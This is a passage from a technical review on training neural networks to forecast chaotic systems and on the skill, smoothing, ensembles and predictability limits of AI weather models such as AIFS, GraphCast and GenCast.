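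Clipping, which scales down any gradient above a set size, did much worse in their experiments than the remedy they proposed. This is probably because clipping leaves the gradient's direction unchanged, and the last steps of the most unstable rollouts largely determine that direction.

### Resetting the state during training

Mikhaeil and colleagues reset the model's state from the data at regular intervals during training. The model runs freely for τ steps, then the program computes the loss and replaces the model's state with one inferred from the data, which also cuts the chain of Jacobians. They suggest an interval of ln 2/λ, or 0.69 Lyapunov times, in which a small error doubles on average. For an LSTM trained on the Lorenz system, resetting every 30 steps worked well, but every 5 steps was too often and every 200 too seldom. For temperatures from a German weather station, the best interval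 also agreed with the formula. Mikhaeil and colleagues judged the models by their long-run behaviour, so these results do not show how much longer a forecast lasts.

The reset has to use the data. Cutting the record into windows of the best length, but starting each window from zero or from the model's own last state, gave results as bad as clipping.

Hess, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics*, move the state part of the way back at every step instead. Before each training step, the program replaces x̂ₙ with

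(1 − α)x̂ₙ + αxₙ

With α = 0 this is a free rollout, and with α = 1 it is ordinary one-step training. Each Jacobian in the gradient is multiplied by 1 − α. If σ is the largest factor by which any of the model's Jacobians can stretch an error, then α = 1 − 1/σ keeps the gradients bounded however long the training window is. Unlike choosing the reset interval, choosing α this way does not require an estimate of the Lyapunov exponent.

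Choosing α to guarantee that gradients never explode can make them vanish instead. With a step of 0.01 time units, the Lorenz system can stretch an error by a factor of at most about 1.15 per step, so the guarantee requires α = 0.13. Average growth is only 1.009 per step. With α = 0.13, a contribution to the gradient that grows at this average rate shrinks to 27% of its size after ten steps and 2% after thirty, so the model learns little from longer rollouts. An α of 0.009 would offset the average growth, but gradients could then explode in unstable regions. Hess and colleagues prove that gradients may vanish when the model's Jacobians stretch some directions much more than others, as they do in most chaotic systems.

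### Nayanananda and Xie's comparison of training windows

Local growth rates vary across the attractor, so Nayanananda and Xie tested whether adapting the window length to each starting state improves forecasts. They set a limit β on the growth in any training rollout and estimated each starting state's growth rate over half a Lyapunov time. The adaptive schedule gives each state the longest window for which rate times length stays within β, up to a fixed maximum. A constant schedule with the same limit has to give every state the window that suits the most unstable one in the batch. They proved that the adaptive schedule covers the greatest total trajectory length that β permits.

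The experiment consisted of 305 training runs of neural ODEs, with five runs for each setting. Of these, 120 used Lorenz-63, 120 used Lorenz-96 with 40 variables, and 65 used the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. The budgets of 0.5, 1 and 2 allow small errors to grow by estimated factors of 1.6, 2.7 and 7.4. Besides the two main schedules, the runs included fixed windows, a window that lengthened during training, and windows split into pieces. When a window is split, each piece starts from the data, and the loss penalizes any mismatch between the end of one piece and the start of the next.

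The table gives valid prediction times on Lorenz-63 at a threshold of 0.3. Window lengths and valid times are both in Lyapunov times.

| Training windows | Valid prediction time |
|---|---|
| Fixed, 0.1 to 0.5 | 4.05 to 4.72 |
| Fixed, 1 | 0.54 |
| Fixed, 2 | 0.35 |
| Lengthening from 0.1 to 1 | 4.41 |
| Constant for each budget, at most 0.5 | 4.23, 4.20, 4.16 |
| Adaptive, at most 0.5 | 4.13, 4.33, 4.70 |
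| Constant for each budget, at most 2 | 4.24, 4.41, 4.36 |
| Adaptive, at most 2 | 4.07, 2.67, 1.96 |
| Length 1, in 2, 3 or 5 linked pieces | 4.15, 5.08, 5.13 |

Rows with a budget list the results for β = 0.5, 1 and 2. With windows of at most half a Lyapunov time, the adaptive schedule covered 2.1 to 4.3 times as much trajectory as the constant one, but its forecasts were not consistently better. The largest gain, 0.54 Lyapunov times at β = 2, has a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 1.13, so a useful improvement remains possible. The adaptive schedule gives long windows less weight in the loss. When this weighting was removed, the result at β = 2 fell from 4.70 to 4.30, so the longer coverage alone probably does not explain the apparent gain. Each training update also took about four times as long with the adaptive schedule, because rollouts of different lengths must run in separate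 groups.

Allowing windows of up to two Lyapunov times made the adaptive schedule much worse at the two larger budgets. On the Lorenz attractor, growth over a short window is a poor predictor of later growth, and the schedule gives its longest windows to the states that look most stable. For states that received a full window of two Lyapunov times at β = 1, Nayanananda and Xie found that errors grew by an average factor of about 11 (exp 2.43), compared with the short-window estimate of 1.8 (exp 0.60). At the end of training, the gradients were 0.07 and 1.0 for the two larger budgets, compared with about 0.0004 and 0.001 for the constant schedule. This fits the theory of exploding gradients, but the longer maximum window also changed the weighting and the amount of computation, so the experiment does not isolate the cause.

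Fixed windows of one or two Lyapunov times failed outright, but the schedule that lengthened its windows to one Lyapunov time did well. One reason may be that the gradient is a product of the error and the sensitivity. If the model is already accurate when the windows become long, its small errors keep the gradient manageable. Validation may also have selected a checkpoint saved before the windows became long. GraphCast's training likewise increased the number of steps gradually, from one to twelve. Twelve six-hour steps cover three days, which is roughly one Lyapunov time at the rates usually quoted for the atmosphere.

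The linked pieces gave the longest forecasts, about 0.4 Lyapunov times longer than the best single window. This is equivalent to starting with an error about a third smaller. Each update took six times as much computation, and many of these runs reached the limit on training length, so their results might have improved with longer training.

The schedule hardly mattered on the other two systems. Most Kuramoto–Sivashinsky models lasted 2.2 to 2.4 Lyapunov times, and training with a fixed window of one Lyapunov time reached only 2.16 after 9 to 14 hours per run. Nearly all the Lorenz-96 models lasted 1.37 to 1.39 Lyapunov times. The Lorenz-96 runs are a weak test because the best validation scores came early in training, before the budgets had reached their intended size.

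Vejendla varied the order of the training systems, from periodic to strongly chaotic, rather than the window length. After brief further training on the target series, models trained in this order forecast sunspots, electricity demand, heart signals and El Niño temperatures within the error limit for about 35 to 40% more steps than models trained in random order. For sunspots, the horizon rose from 26 to 36 months. These series are noisy and have no agreed Lyapunov exponent, so it is hard to tell whether this order slowed error growth or just made the first steps more accurate.

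### Training on perturbed states

Noise injection trains a model to handle inaccurate inputs without any rollout. It adds random noise to the true state xₙ but keeps the true next state xₙ₊₁ as the target. The loss is the ordinary squared error, and the method requires almost no extra work beyond choosing a noise level.

The logistic-map model with a spurious exponent shows why this works:

F̂(x, p) = 4x(1 − x) + a(x − 4p(1 − p))

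Clean data do not determine the value of a. Adding independent noise of variance σ² to the present value x and the previous value p raises the average loss by about (8 + 9a²)σ², which is smallest at a = 0, where the extra error growth disappears. The noise supplies the missing information about what the model should do off the attractor.

Noise also introduces a bias. From a perturbed state, the true system would go to a perturbed next state, but the target is the unperturbed one. For a linear map, the best fit multiplies the true slope in each direction by

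v/(v + σ²)

where v is the variance of the data in that direction. Across a thin attractor v is close to zero, so the model learns to remove the deviation. Along the attractor v is large. With v = 1 and noise of 0.01, the slope is too small by one part in ten thousand, which reduces error growth by about 1% over the 110 steps of a Lyapunov time. Much stronger noise would suppress the chaos that the model is meant to reproduce.

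The pushforward trick replaces the random noise with the model's own errors. The model takes one or more steps from a true state, and the result is used as a fixed input for the next step. The loss penalises only the error of that next step, and gradients are computed through it alone. This avoids exploding gradients and needs no more memory than one-step training, although the extra forward steps take time. The perturbations are also realistic, since they are the errors that occur in a rollout. But a network makes the same error whenever it starts from the same state, so it can learn to undo that error instead of responding to it as the true system would.

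### Refining the small scales

Because of spectral bias, networks represent short waves badly. Ainslie and colleagues found that the short-wave error after several steps depends on how much short-wave error each step introduces, not on short waves being amplified more than long ones. This suggests making each step more accurate.

PDE-Refiner, which Phillip Lippe and colleagues introduced in 2023, aims to slow error growth by repeated denoising. The network first predicts the next state. In each refinement, the program adds a little noise to the prediction, the network estimates that noise from the noisy prediction and the current state, and the program subtracts the estimate. The noise is weaker in each successive refinement. When training on refinements, the network receives the current state and a noisy copy of the true next state, and the loss penalises the error in its noise estimate.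 Weak noise hides only features of about its own amplitude or smaller, so each noise level focuses the training on features of a different amplitude. With K refinements, each forecast step takes K + 1 evaluations of the network.

Chakraborty and colleagues change the loss instead. They divide the waves into bands of similar wavelength, compute the predicted and true energy in each, and add to the loss the average over all bands of

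(1 − predicted energy / true energy)²

A band with a millionth of the strongest band's energy then counts just as much in the penalty. Computing the penalty requires an extra Fourier transform for each training state. Because the penalty doesn't depend on where the waves are, a model trained with it can produce the right amount of fine detail in the wrong place. The penalty directly improves realism and stability, but it makes forecasts accurate for longer only if the incorrect energy was disturbing the larger scales.

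### Matching Jacobians and sensitivities

If the model's Jacobian is wrong, training can correct it explicitly. Bangera and Gupta continued the training of their networks with a penalty on the difference between the network's Jacobian and the solver's:

penalty = |(Ĵ(xₙ) − J(xₙ))v|²

where v is a direction of length 1. In their main method, v is the direction of the network's current rollout error, which they find by running the network for up to 19 steps from a true state. Only this direction matters for the rollout, because the Jacobian acts on the error and on nothing else. For comparison they also used random directions, input noise equal to the typical one-step error, and further one-step training. The table gives the error after one Lyapunov time divided by its value before the extra training, for networks of 8,000 to 10,000 parameters.

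| Extra training | ρ up to 1.25 | ρ between 1.25 and 4 | ρ of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step loss only | 0.97 | 1.08 | 1.50 |
| Input noise | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Jacobian, random directions | 1.71 | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| Jacobian, error direction | 1.73 | 0.82 | 0.13 |

Jacobian matching made forecasts worse where the networks added little error growth of their own. When larger networks of about 33,000 parameters are also counted, the error fell by more than 10% for only 1 of 34 networks with ρ up to 1.25, but for all 20 with ρ of 4 or more. Among these 20, the error became 8 times smaller for the small networks and 55 times smaller for the large ones. If the remaining error grows at the system's own rate, it takes about 2 more Lyapunov times for the small networks, and 4 more for the large ones, to reach the level that the original networks reached after one. Bangera and Gupta chose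 the limits of 1.25 and 4 after seeing the results, but the pattern also held for nearby limits and when the error was measured after 0.5 or 1.5 Lyapunov times.

Penalising the error direction rather than random directions lowered the error by only another 14% for the small networks and 31% for the large ones, although with 256 grid points it could in theory be up to 256 times as efficient. Correcting a smooth network in many random directions probably also corrects it in the error direction.

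Input noise did nearly as well as the error-directed penalty on the small networks, and the difference was not statistically significant. In the one comparison on larger networks, noise was better in all five runs, after Bangera and Gupta had tried three noise levels. Noise is also far easier to use, because the Jacobian penalty needs a solver that can compute how small changes propagate, which weather centres have only in the form of special linearised models. All the extra training of the larger networks, including some unreported variants, took about 70 GPU-hours, compared with 18 for their original training.

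Behroozi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-Constrained Neural Operators for Data-Efficient Forward and Inverse Modeling*, reduce the computation by sampling rows of the Jacobian, each of which describes how one output value depends on all the inputs. For every batch, they pick a few rows at random and penalise the difference between the network's rows and the solver's. The solver's rows come from an adjoint calculation, which works backwards from an output to the inputs. On a benchmark of two-dimensional turbulent flow, this reduced the final rollout error of a Fourier neural operator from 0.276 to 0.086. The rollouts covered 25 seconds, twice the period used for training. The study gives no Lyapunov exponent for this flow, so the result does not show how well the method would work on a strongly chaotic system.

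When the true Jacobian is unknown, the data can provide a substitute. The method in *Watch your neighbors* finds recorded states close to a given state and tracks where they went next. It penalises the model for moving and deforming this cloud of neighbours differently from the data. To limit the effect of measurement noise, it leaves out neighbours closer than eight times the noise level. On three small chaotic systems, the method learned much more accurate Jacobians than ordinary training did, but the valid prediction time improved only when the training data were noisy. With little noise, ordinary training on ten-step rollouts did just as well, which agrees with Bangera and Gupta's finding that a better Jacobian helps only if the old one was amplifying errors.

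### The cost in one-step accuracy

Rollout training and Jacobian matching can both make individual steps less accurate. Bangera and Gupta give a simple rule for when this is worthwhile. Suppose the extra training multiplies all one-step errors by c and brings the amplification ratio down from ρ to 1. Then

new rollout error / old rollout error = c/ρ

For the small networks with ρ above 1.25, c was typically 2.2, so only those with a ratio above about 2.2 could benefit. The measured changes followed the rule closely, with correlations of 0.88 for the small networks and 0.99 for the large ones. However, finding c requires retraining the model, so the rule is more useful for explaining a gain than for predicting it.

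Jacobian matching can either lower or raise one-step accuracy. For the larger networks, the one-step error fell by about a third, which Bangera and Gupta attribute to incomplete original training. In *Second-order consistency for learning chaotic dynamics via randomized Jacobian matching*, matching Jacobians at randomly perturbed states gave a loss on unseen states of the attractor 126 times smaller than ordinary training did. If that loss is a squared error, the typical error was about 11 times smaller. The effect on accuracy probably depends on the network's capacity and the amount of training data. Jacobians act as extra data, which helps a network with spare capacity and few examples, but a network that is already too small for its task has to give up some accuracy to fit them. Behroozi and colleagues likewise found the largest benefit with few training samples.

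The trade-off is easiest to see in a system without chaos. *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026) trained a residual network to move a pattern along a line at constant speed, using rollouts of different lengths. Networks trained with shorter rollouts were trained for longer to compensate. The table gives the median rollout error of 50 networks, with dashes for unreported values.

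| Forecast step | Trained on 1 step | On 5 steps | On 10 steps | On 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.049 | 0.039 | 0.035 | 0.082 |
| 50 | 0.951 | 0.685 | 0.088 | 0.169 |
| 150 | – | – | 0.799 | 0.418 |

Compared with training on single steps, training on ten-step rollouts made the error five times larger at the first step and eleven times smaller at the fiftieth. After ten steps, the error of the network trained on single steps was about 11 times its one-step error, as if the errors from each step added together without cancelling. For the network trained on ten-step rollouts, it was only about 4 times the one-step error, so the errors must have partly cancelled. The best rollout length for training depends on how far ahead the model has to predict. Training on fifteen-step rollouts gave the worst results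 up to step 20 and the best at step 150.

*From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* shows an unusually favourable case for slowing error growth, because the true system does not amplify errors and nearly all the growth came from the networks. Sankaran and colleagues also trained their neural solvers further on rollouts, and the resulting models were less accurate for a single step. On chaotic systems, such training may make single steps less accurate without slowing error growth much, because the growth due to chaos remains.

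### Adding known equations

A hybrid model combines known but imperfect equations with a learned correction, so the network has to learn only what the equations get wrong. Suppose a network can learn any function to within 1%. If it learns the whole change over one step, its one-step error is 1% of that change. If the equations already predict the change to within 1%, the network has to learn only the remainder, so its error is a hundred times smaller. By the horizon formula, this adds 4.6 Lyapunov times to a forecast that starts from the exact state. The equations also supply most of the Jacobian, including the contraction towards the attractor, which the training data don't determine.

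*Forecasting chaotic dynamic using hybrid system* (2025) tested such a combination, using equations with inaccurate parameters, on Lorenz-63, the Rössler system and another small atmospheric model by Lorenz. The hybrid's forecasts diverged from the true trajectory significantly more slowly than those of either component alone. This could be due to smaller initial errors rather than a smaller Lyapunov exponent, since an error that starts a hundred times smaller also rises a hundred times more slowly in absolute terms if the exponential rate is the same.

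These are favourable tests, because a wrong parameter in a small system leaves a simple, smooth remainder to learn. When the equations omit small-scale processes, as those in weather models do, the remainder also depends on variables that the model does not contain. A network can learn the average of this remainder, but the unpredictable part remains as a one-step error.

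## How far AI weather forecasts stay accurate

A weather forecast starts from an analysis, an estimate of the present atmosphere that forecasting centres make by combining the latest observations with a short earlier forecast. In the horizon formula, e₀ is the error of the analysis and cε represents the model's own errors. The standard of comparison for AI models is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The best AI forecasts of large-scale weather now stay accurate between a third of a day and a day longer than those of the IFS.

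### Separating starting error from model error

One way to isolate the model's share of forecast error is to simulate a forecast with a perfect model. In *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*, Craig and Selz started several runs of one physics-based model from slightly different states, which differed by as much as the uncertainty in ECMWF's analyses. The runs use the same equations, so they diverge only because their starting states differ. The energy of this difference reached half its saturation level, which Craig and Selz equate with an anomaly correlation (ACC) of about 0.6, after 8.5 days. Real ECMWF forecasts reach the same level after 7 days, so model error shortens accurate forecasts by about 1.5 days. If the analyses are less accurate than Craig and Selz assumed, errors in the starting state account for part of that loss.

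Another test starts the same model from two different analyses. In *HealDA*, Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) built a network that estimates the state of the atmosphere directly from observations. They started three existing AI models from its analyses and from ERA5's on 128 dates in 2022. HealDA's estimates of the 500 hPa height differed from ERA5's by about 5 metres, twice as much as ECMWF's operational analyses did.

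The error curves from the two starts were nearly parallel. Starting from HealDA reduced lead time by 12 to 18 hours in FourCastNet 3, about 12 hours in Aurora and 18 to 24 hours in a model called FengWu. Each model therefore amplifies errors at about the same rate from either start. A model that adds the same new errors to both sets of forecasts would also produce parallel curves, so they do not show that the models are free of error.

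### What halving the starting error buys

How much a more accurate initial state helps depends on how quickly errors double. Gupta and colleagues describe the doubling time as roughly a day, but errors grow more slowly in their own scores. In 2022, the global error of ECMWF's ensemble-mean forecast of 500 hPa geopotential rose from 47 to 280 m²/s² between day 1 and day 5, doubling every 1.6 days. For FourCastNet 3 started from HealDA, the doubling time was 1.8 days. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports doubling times of 1.5 to 2.3 days for a group of AI models by one method and 1.4 to 1.5 days by another. These figures apply to errors as large as those in today's forecasts, and much smaller errors grow faster.

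A doubling time of 1.6 days corresponds to a growth rate of 0.43 per day, so halving the starting error would add 1.6 days to a perfect model's forecasts. Real models gain less because their own errors remain. At this growth rate, the 1.5 days that Craig and Selz attribute to the model correspond to a factor of 1.9 in the effective starting error. The table shows what this implies for a model like the IFS, depending on how the starting error and the model error combine.

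| Model error | Gain from halving the starting error | Loss from doubling it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 days | 1.6 days |
| Adds directly to the starting error | 0.7 days | 1.0 days |
| Independent of the starting error, so that squares add | 0.3 days | 0.7 days |

The HealDA experiment is a rough test of the last column, since Gupta and colleagues estimate that HealDA's errors are about twice those of ERA5. The observed loss of 0.5 to 1 day is well below 1.6 days and fits the rows with model error. But some of HealDA's extra error may be in patterns that barely grow, in which case the models could be better than this comparison suggests.

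Better starting states depend on better models and better use of data as well as on more observations. Craig and Selz cite a comparison of ECMWF's operational forecasts with forecasts from ERA5, which uses one fixed model and one fixed method of analysis. Between 2002 and 2018, the time until the ACC of 500 hPa height fell below 0.8 lengthened by 1.1 days in the operational forecasts and by 0.3 days in the ERA5 forecasts. New observations therefore explain only about a quarter of the improvement, and the rest came from better models and better use of the data.

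### Corrections fitted with hindsight

Once the weather has happened, one can search for the starting state that would have given the best forecast. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) did this with GraphCast for 36 dates in 2017, using gradient descent to adjust the starting state until the ten-day rollout followed ERA5 as closely as possible. This reduced the forecast loss by 79%, which could mean that most of GraphCast's error comes from the starting state.

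Vonich and Hakim then left the starting state unchanged and fitted a small correction to GraphCast's weights for each date, which reduced the loss by 76%. Correcting both the starting state and the weights reduced it by 80%, and this result hardly changed when they shifted the emphasis from one correction to the other. A good fit within one model therefore cannot show whether the starting state or the weights caused the forecast error, because correcting either one can compensate for errors in the other.

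A real improvement in the starting state should help any good model. The adjusted states reduced GraphCast's average error in 500 hPa height over ten days by 79%, but Pangu-Weather's by only 14%. Most of the adjustment must therefore have compensated for GraphCast's own errors or fitted details of one trajectory.

Vonich and Hakim repeated the search, this time accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both models. The resulting states reduced the error by 31% in GraphCast and 21% in Pangu-Weather. At a growth rate of 0.43 per day, an error that starts 21% smaller reaches a given size about half a day later. This is a reasonable estimate of how much a better analysis could have helped, though both models learned from ERA5 and may share some of its faults.

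The weight corrections from this second search are harder to interpret, because a correction for a persistent fault in GraphCast should have helped with both sets of starting states. Together with the new starting states, they brought GraphCast's error reduction back to 75%. With the original ERA5 states, they improved the forecast by 7% on the first day but made it 9% worse on day 5.

### Current skill

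ECMWF runs its own AI model, AIFS, alongside the IFS and starts both from the same analyses. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) evaluates version 1.1.0 of AIFS Single, which produces one forecast at a time. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) gives the centre's official scores for several AI models.

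| Source | Variable and measure | Region and period | AI lead over the IFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moldovan and colleagues | 500 hPa height and 850 hPa temperature, ACC | Northern Hemisphere, 2023 | 12–24 hours |
| Haiden and colleagues | 500 hPa height, time until ACC falls to 0.86 | Northern extratropics, up to 2025 | About 8 hours |
| Moldovan and colleagues | 24-hour rainfall, skill score | Both hemispheres and tropics, 2023 | About 1 day |
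| Haiden and colleagues | Position of tropical cyclones | Global, July 2024 to June 2025 | About 12 hours |

The official comparison uses an ACC threshold of 0.86, which is much stricter than the usual 0.6. In the chart by Haiden and colleagues, the ACC of even the best models falls to 0.86 before day 7. If errors follow Lorenz's growth law with a rate of 0.43 per day, the ACC of a sharp forecast takes about another two and a half days to fall to 0.6. The leading AI models would then have useful skill for 500 hPa height in the northern extratropics until roughly day 9, and the IFS until about a third of a day earlier. Craig and Selz give 7 days for ECMWF, but they measure the energy of the difference, which is stricter if it gives more weight to small features than height does.

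Haiden (2026) reports that AIFS has a 10% smaller error than the IFS in five-day forecasts of 500 hPa height and 850 hPa temperature. At the same growth rate, this corresponds to a gain of about six hours in forecast time, close to the official figure of a third of a day. The larger gain that Moldovan and colleagues found may partly reflect the later lead times they included. Errors grow more slowly as they approach saturation, so the same percentage difference then corresponds to more hours.

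The IFS has also improved since 2023. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, an upgrade in late 2024 brought the largest gain in skill in over a decade. Haiden and colleagues note that the gap between AI and physics-based models tends to narrow unless developers retrain the AI models on recent analyses. The IFS has already overtaken Pangu-Weather in five-day forecasts of 500 hPa height.

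An AI model can produce worse forecasts from a more accurate analysis if that analysis differs from the states the model was trained on, so starting error and model error are not fully independent. When ECMWF prepared a new version of the IFS in 2026, the existing AIFS ensemble performed worse from the new analyses than from the old ones. ECMWF therefore fine-tuned a second version of AIFS on the new data and introduced it with the new IFS on 12 May 2026.

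Comparisons between separate studies are less reliable than those within one evaluation. Gupta and colleagues show that an apparent skill curve can shift by 12 to 24 hours depending on which reference analysis is used or how far past the starting time its observations extend. That shift is as large as the AI models' whole lead over the IFS, and a gain of 24 hours has typically taken a decade of model development.

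### Why forecasts grow smoother

Part of an AI model's advantage can come from smoothing, since squared error rewards a forecast of the average outcome. If a storm could be in either of two places in a week, the best forecast by this measure is a broad, weak low-pressure area covering both. A sharp forecast that puts the storm in the wrong place is penalized twice, once where it predicted the storm and once where the storm actually was.

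On the first day, the possible states are still similar, so averaging them removes little detail. Small features become unpredictable first and disappear from the average, followed by larger ones. A model trained on rollouts with squared error learns to predict this average. AIFS Single is trained first on single six-hour steps, then on rollouts that lengthen gradually to 12 steps, or 72 hours. Moldovan and colleagues found that the model already smoothed its forecasts after the first stage, and more so after the second. Craig and Selz point out that the loss no longer constrains the model at lead times longer than the training rollouts.

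Developers can partly choose how much a model smooths its forecasts. Moldovan and colleagues write that aggressive rollout training can considerably improve headline scores, and that they settled on a compromise between scores and realistic fields. The IFS ensemble shows how much averaging alone can raise scores. From August 2024 to July 2025, the ensemble mean had a higher ACC for 500 hPa height in the northern extratropics than AIFS Single or GraphCast, both of which scored higher than the single IFS forecast.

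Smoothing removes extremes. In Europe in 2023, AIFS predicted too few days with more than 10 mm of rain. AIFS also predicted intermediate cloud cover too often, whereas observed skies are usually almost clear or almost overcast. Its tropical cyclones were too weak, although it predicted their positions more accurately than the IFS did. The IFS predicted their central pressure better until about day 4. After that, IFS storms tended to stay too intense, and AIFS had the smaller pressure error.

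A forecast can have accurate large-scale patterns without being smooth. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) describes a version of the IFS that continually adjusts its large-scale flow towards an AIFS forecast and computes the smaller scales from its own equations. This hybrid scored better than the ordinary IFS on most measures of error and correlation, and kept sharper gradients than AIFS Single. Much of the AI model's advantage must therefore lie in the large scales, and that part does not come only from error scores favouring smooth forecasts.

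### Forecasting a distribution

An ensemble forecast gives many possible futures, called members, each as sharp as real weather, instead of averaging them into one. The share of members with heavy rain at a place estimates the probability of heavy rain there. No member follows the true trajectory for longer than a good single forecast would, but comparing members shows which features are still predictable.

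The members of a physics-based ensemble start from different estimates of the present state. *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026) explains that ECMWF creates these estimates by adding two kinds of perturbation to its analysis. One kind comes from repeating the analysis many times with perturbed inputs, and the other comes from patterns chosen because they grow quickly. ECMWF also makes random changes to the physics to represent model error.

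AI ensembles also use random numbers inside the model. GenCast, from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model with a 12-hour step. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig) describes it as drawing samples from a distribution of possible weather. At each step, a network starts with random noise and removes it in stages, guided by the two previous states, to produce a plausible next state. A new set of random numbers gives a different forecast from the same starting state.

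ECMWF's AIFS-CRPS instead produces several members during training and scores them together. The members all start from the same state, so they can differ only through random inputs to the network. The score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For M members xᵢ and an observed value y, its "fair" version is

CRPS = (1/M) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M(M − 1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

and lower values are better. The first term is the average distance of the members from the observation. The second gives credit for the distances between members, which removes the incentive to place them all at the average. Dividing by M(M − 1) keeps the expected score from depending on the number of members. AIFS-CRPS uses a slightly modified version, the "almost fair" CRPS.

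The table shows how the score differs from squared error in a simple case. It gives the expected score of three forecasts when the possible outcomes follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| One random, realistic outcome | 2σ² | 1.13σ |
| The average outcome | σ² | 0.80σ |
| Large ensemble with the correct distribution | σ² (for its mean) | 0.56σ |

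The last two rows have the same squared error, but the ensemble has a clearly better CRPS. Training on CRPS therefore favors models that keep the right amount of variability.

### Spread, error and ensemble scores

If an ensemble represents the forecast uncertainty correctly, the observed weather behaves like one more member. The spread, which is the typical distance of the members from the ensemble mean, should then equal the root-mean-square error of that mean. If the spread is too small, the forecast is overconfident. For the IFS ensemble in the northern extratropics in winter 2024–25, Haiden and colleagues found that the spread matched the error very well for 500 hPa height but was too small for 850 hPa temperature.

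An ensemble's spread should match its error on average and also vary with it from one forecast to the next, because some starting states are much more predictable than others. Haiden and colleagues sorted forecasts by their spread and checked whether those with more spread had larger errors. The spread was only a moderate guide to the error on day 1, but by day 6 it was a good guide in most of the global ensembles, so forecasters can tell fairly reliably which six-day forecasts to trust.

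An ensemble's spread also depends on how the ensemble is started. When all of FourCastNet 3's members started from a single HealDA analysis, they had too little spread at first because they did not represent the uncertainty in the starting state. At day 5, the ensemble's global CRPS for 500 hPa geopotential in 2022 was 138 m²/s², compared with 115 for ECMWF's IFS ensemble, both measured against ERA5. This put it less than a day of lead time behind. Gupta and colleagues note that both GenCast and FourCastNet 3 have outperformed the IFS ensemble when started from conventional analyses.

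ECMWF put an AIFS ensemble of 51 forecasts into operation on 1 July 2025. Haiden and colleagues report that in its first two months it had a substantial advantage over the IFS ensemble for 850 hPa and two-metre temperature in the northern extratropics. The comparison covers only two summer months, but the two-metre forecasts were scored against weather station measurements, so the advantage does not depend on a smooth reference analysis.

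The choice of reference data can greatly affect a forecast's score. In the 2022 scores that Gupta and colleagues collected, the same IFS ensemble forecasts of near-surface temperature had a one-day CRPS of 0.41 °C against ERA5 and 0.30 °C against ECMWF's operational analysis. Scoring each system against its own analysis can therefore favour the one with the smoother analysis.

A change in ensemble spread can also improve or worsen a score when the average forecast changes little. The 2026 version of the IFS reduced an excessive spread in surface winds. Chevallier, Clare and Lang (2026) report in *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* that the IFS ensemble scores for wind and rain became 1 to 3% worse, partly because of this reduction, although the ensemble mean improved by about 1%. The second version of the AIFS ensemble replaced the almost fair CRPS with a loss that compares forecasts at several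 spatial scales. The earlier loss scored each grid point separately, so it could not directly measure whether neighbouring values formed a realistic pattern.

The advantage of AI ensembles is less clear at longer range. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) extends AIFS to forecasts several weeks ahead and compares the fair CRPS of its anomalies with that of the IFS. The model did better than the IFS on tropical winds and temperatures in the stratosphere at almost all lead times and levels, and its average errors in the tropics were more than 5% lower for most variables, but it did worse on tropical 500 hPa height.

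## The butterfly effect in AI weather models

The atmosphere's smallest motions amplify errors much faster than its weather systems do. Each halving of the starting error therefore probably extends the forecast by less than the last, whereas with a single growth rate every extension would be equal. The forecast horizon then approaches a fixed limit of about two weeks, which is the butterfly effect in the strict sense. Leung (2020) points out in *The (real) butterfly effect* that the name comes from a 1972 talk in which Lorenz presented later work on flows with many scales, not from the butterfly-shaped attractor of his 1963 model, with which many people connect it. Most AI weather models show either no such limit or one produced by rounding errors, and researchers disagree about what this means.

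### Why one exponent is not enough

In a flow with many scales, the smallest and fastest eddies determine the largest Lyapunov exponent. An error in one of these eddies saturates while it is still far too small to affect a weather map. The error then grows at the slower rate of the next larger motions, and so on up to the scale of continents.

Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, repeats Lorenz's comparison, from his talk, of how fast errors grow at different scales. Errors in the position and strength of low-pressure systems double about every three days. Errors in the individual clouds inside those systems double faster, and errors in the turbulence within the clouds double faster still. The growth rate therefore depends on the error's size and scale. Lorenz-63 has no separate small scales, so its prediction horizon has no fixed limit.

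### Lorenz's finite limit

In 1969, Lorenz calculated how errors grow in a simplified model of turbulence with roughly the extent and energy of the atmosphere. Predictions remained useful for about an hour for motions the size of a cumulus cloud, a few days for weather systems and a few weeks for the largest motions. Reducing the starting error did not extend these times.

Palmer explains the result with a thought experiment. Suppose that observations are perfect and a weather model forecasts seven days ahead. Its only errors come from treating the air inside each grid box as uniform. Halving the boxes confines these errors to scales half as large, and the forecast gains the time they need to spread back up to the old box size. If errors on the new scales grow twice as fast, the gain is 3.5 days. The next halving gains 1.75 days, and the total is

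7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

Suppose a forecast has a range T, halving its initial error extends that range by rT, and each further halving adds r times as much as the one before. If r is less than 1, the range approaches a finite limit of T/(1 − r) as the initial error shrinks toward zero.

The value of r depends on how the flow's energy is distributed across scales. A reasonable assumption is that errors at wavenumber k grow at the rate that eddies of that size turn over. If the energy falls off as k⁻ᵖ, the turnover time is proportional to k^((p − 3)/2). With p = 5/3, halving the eddy size multiplies the turnover time by 0.63, and the limit is 2.7T. With p = 3, the turnover time is the same at all scales, so every halving adds the same amount of prediction time and there is no limit. Rotunno and Snyder (2008) found the same contrast in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability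 of flows*, using two types of flow, one with each spectrum.

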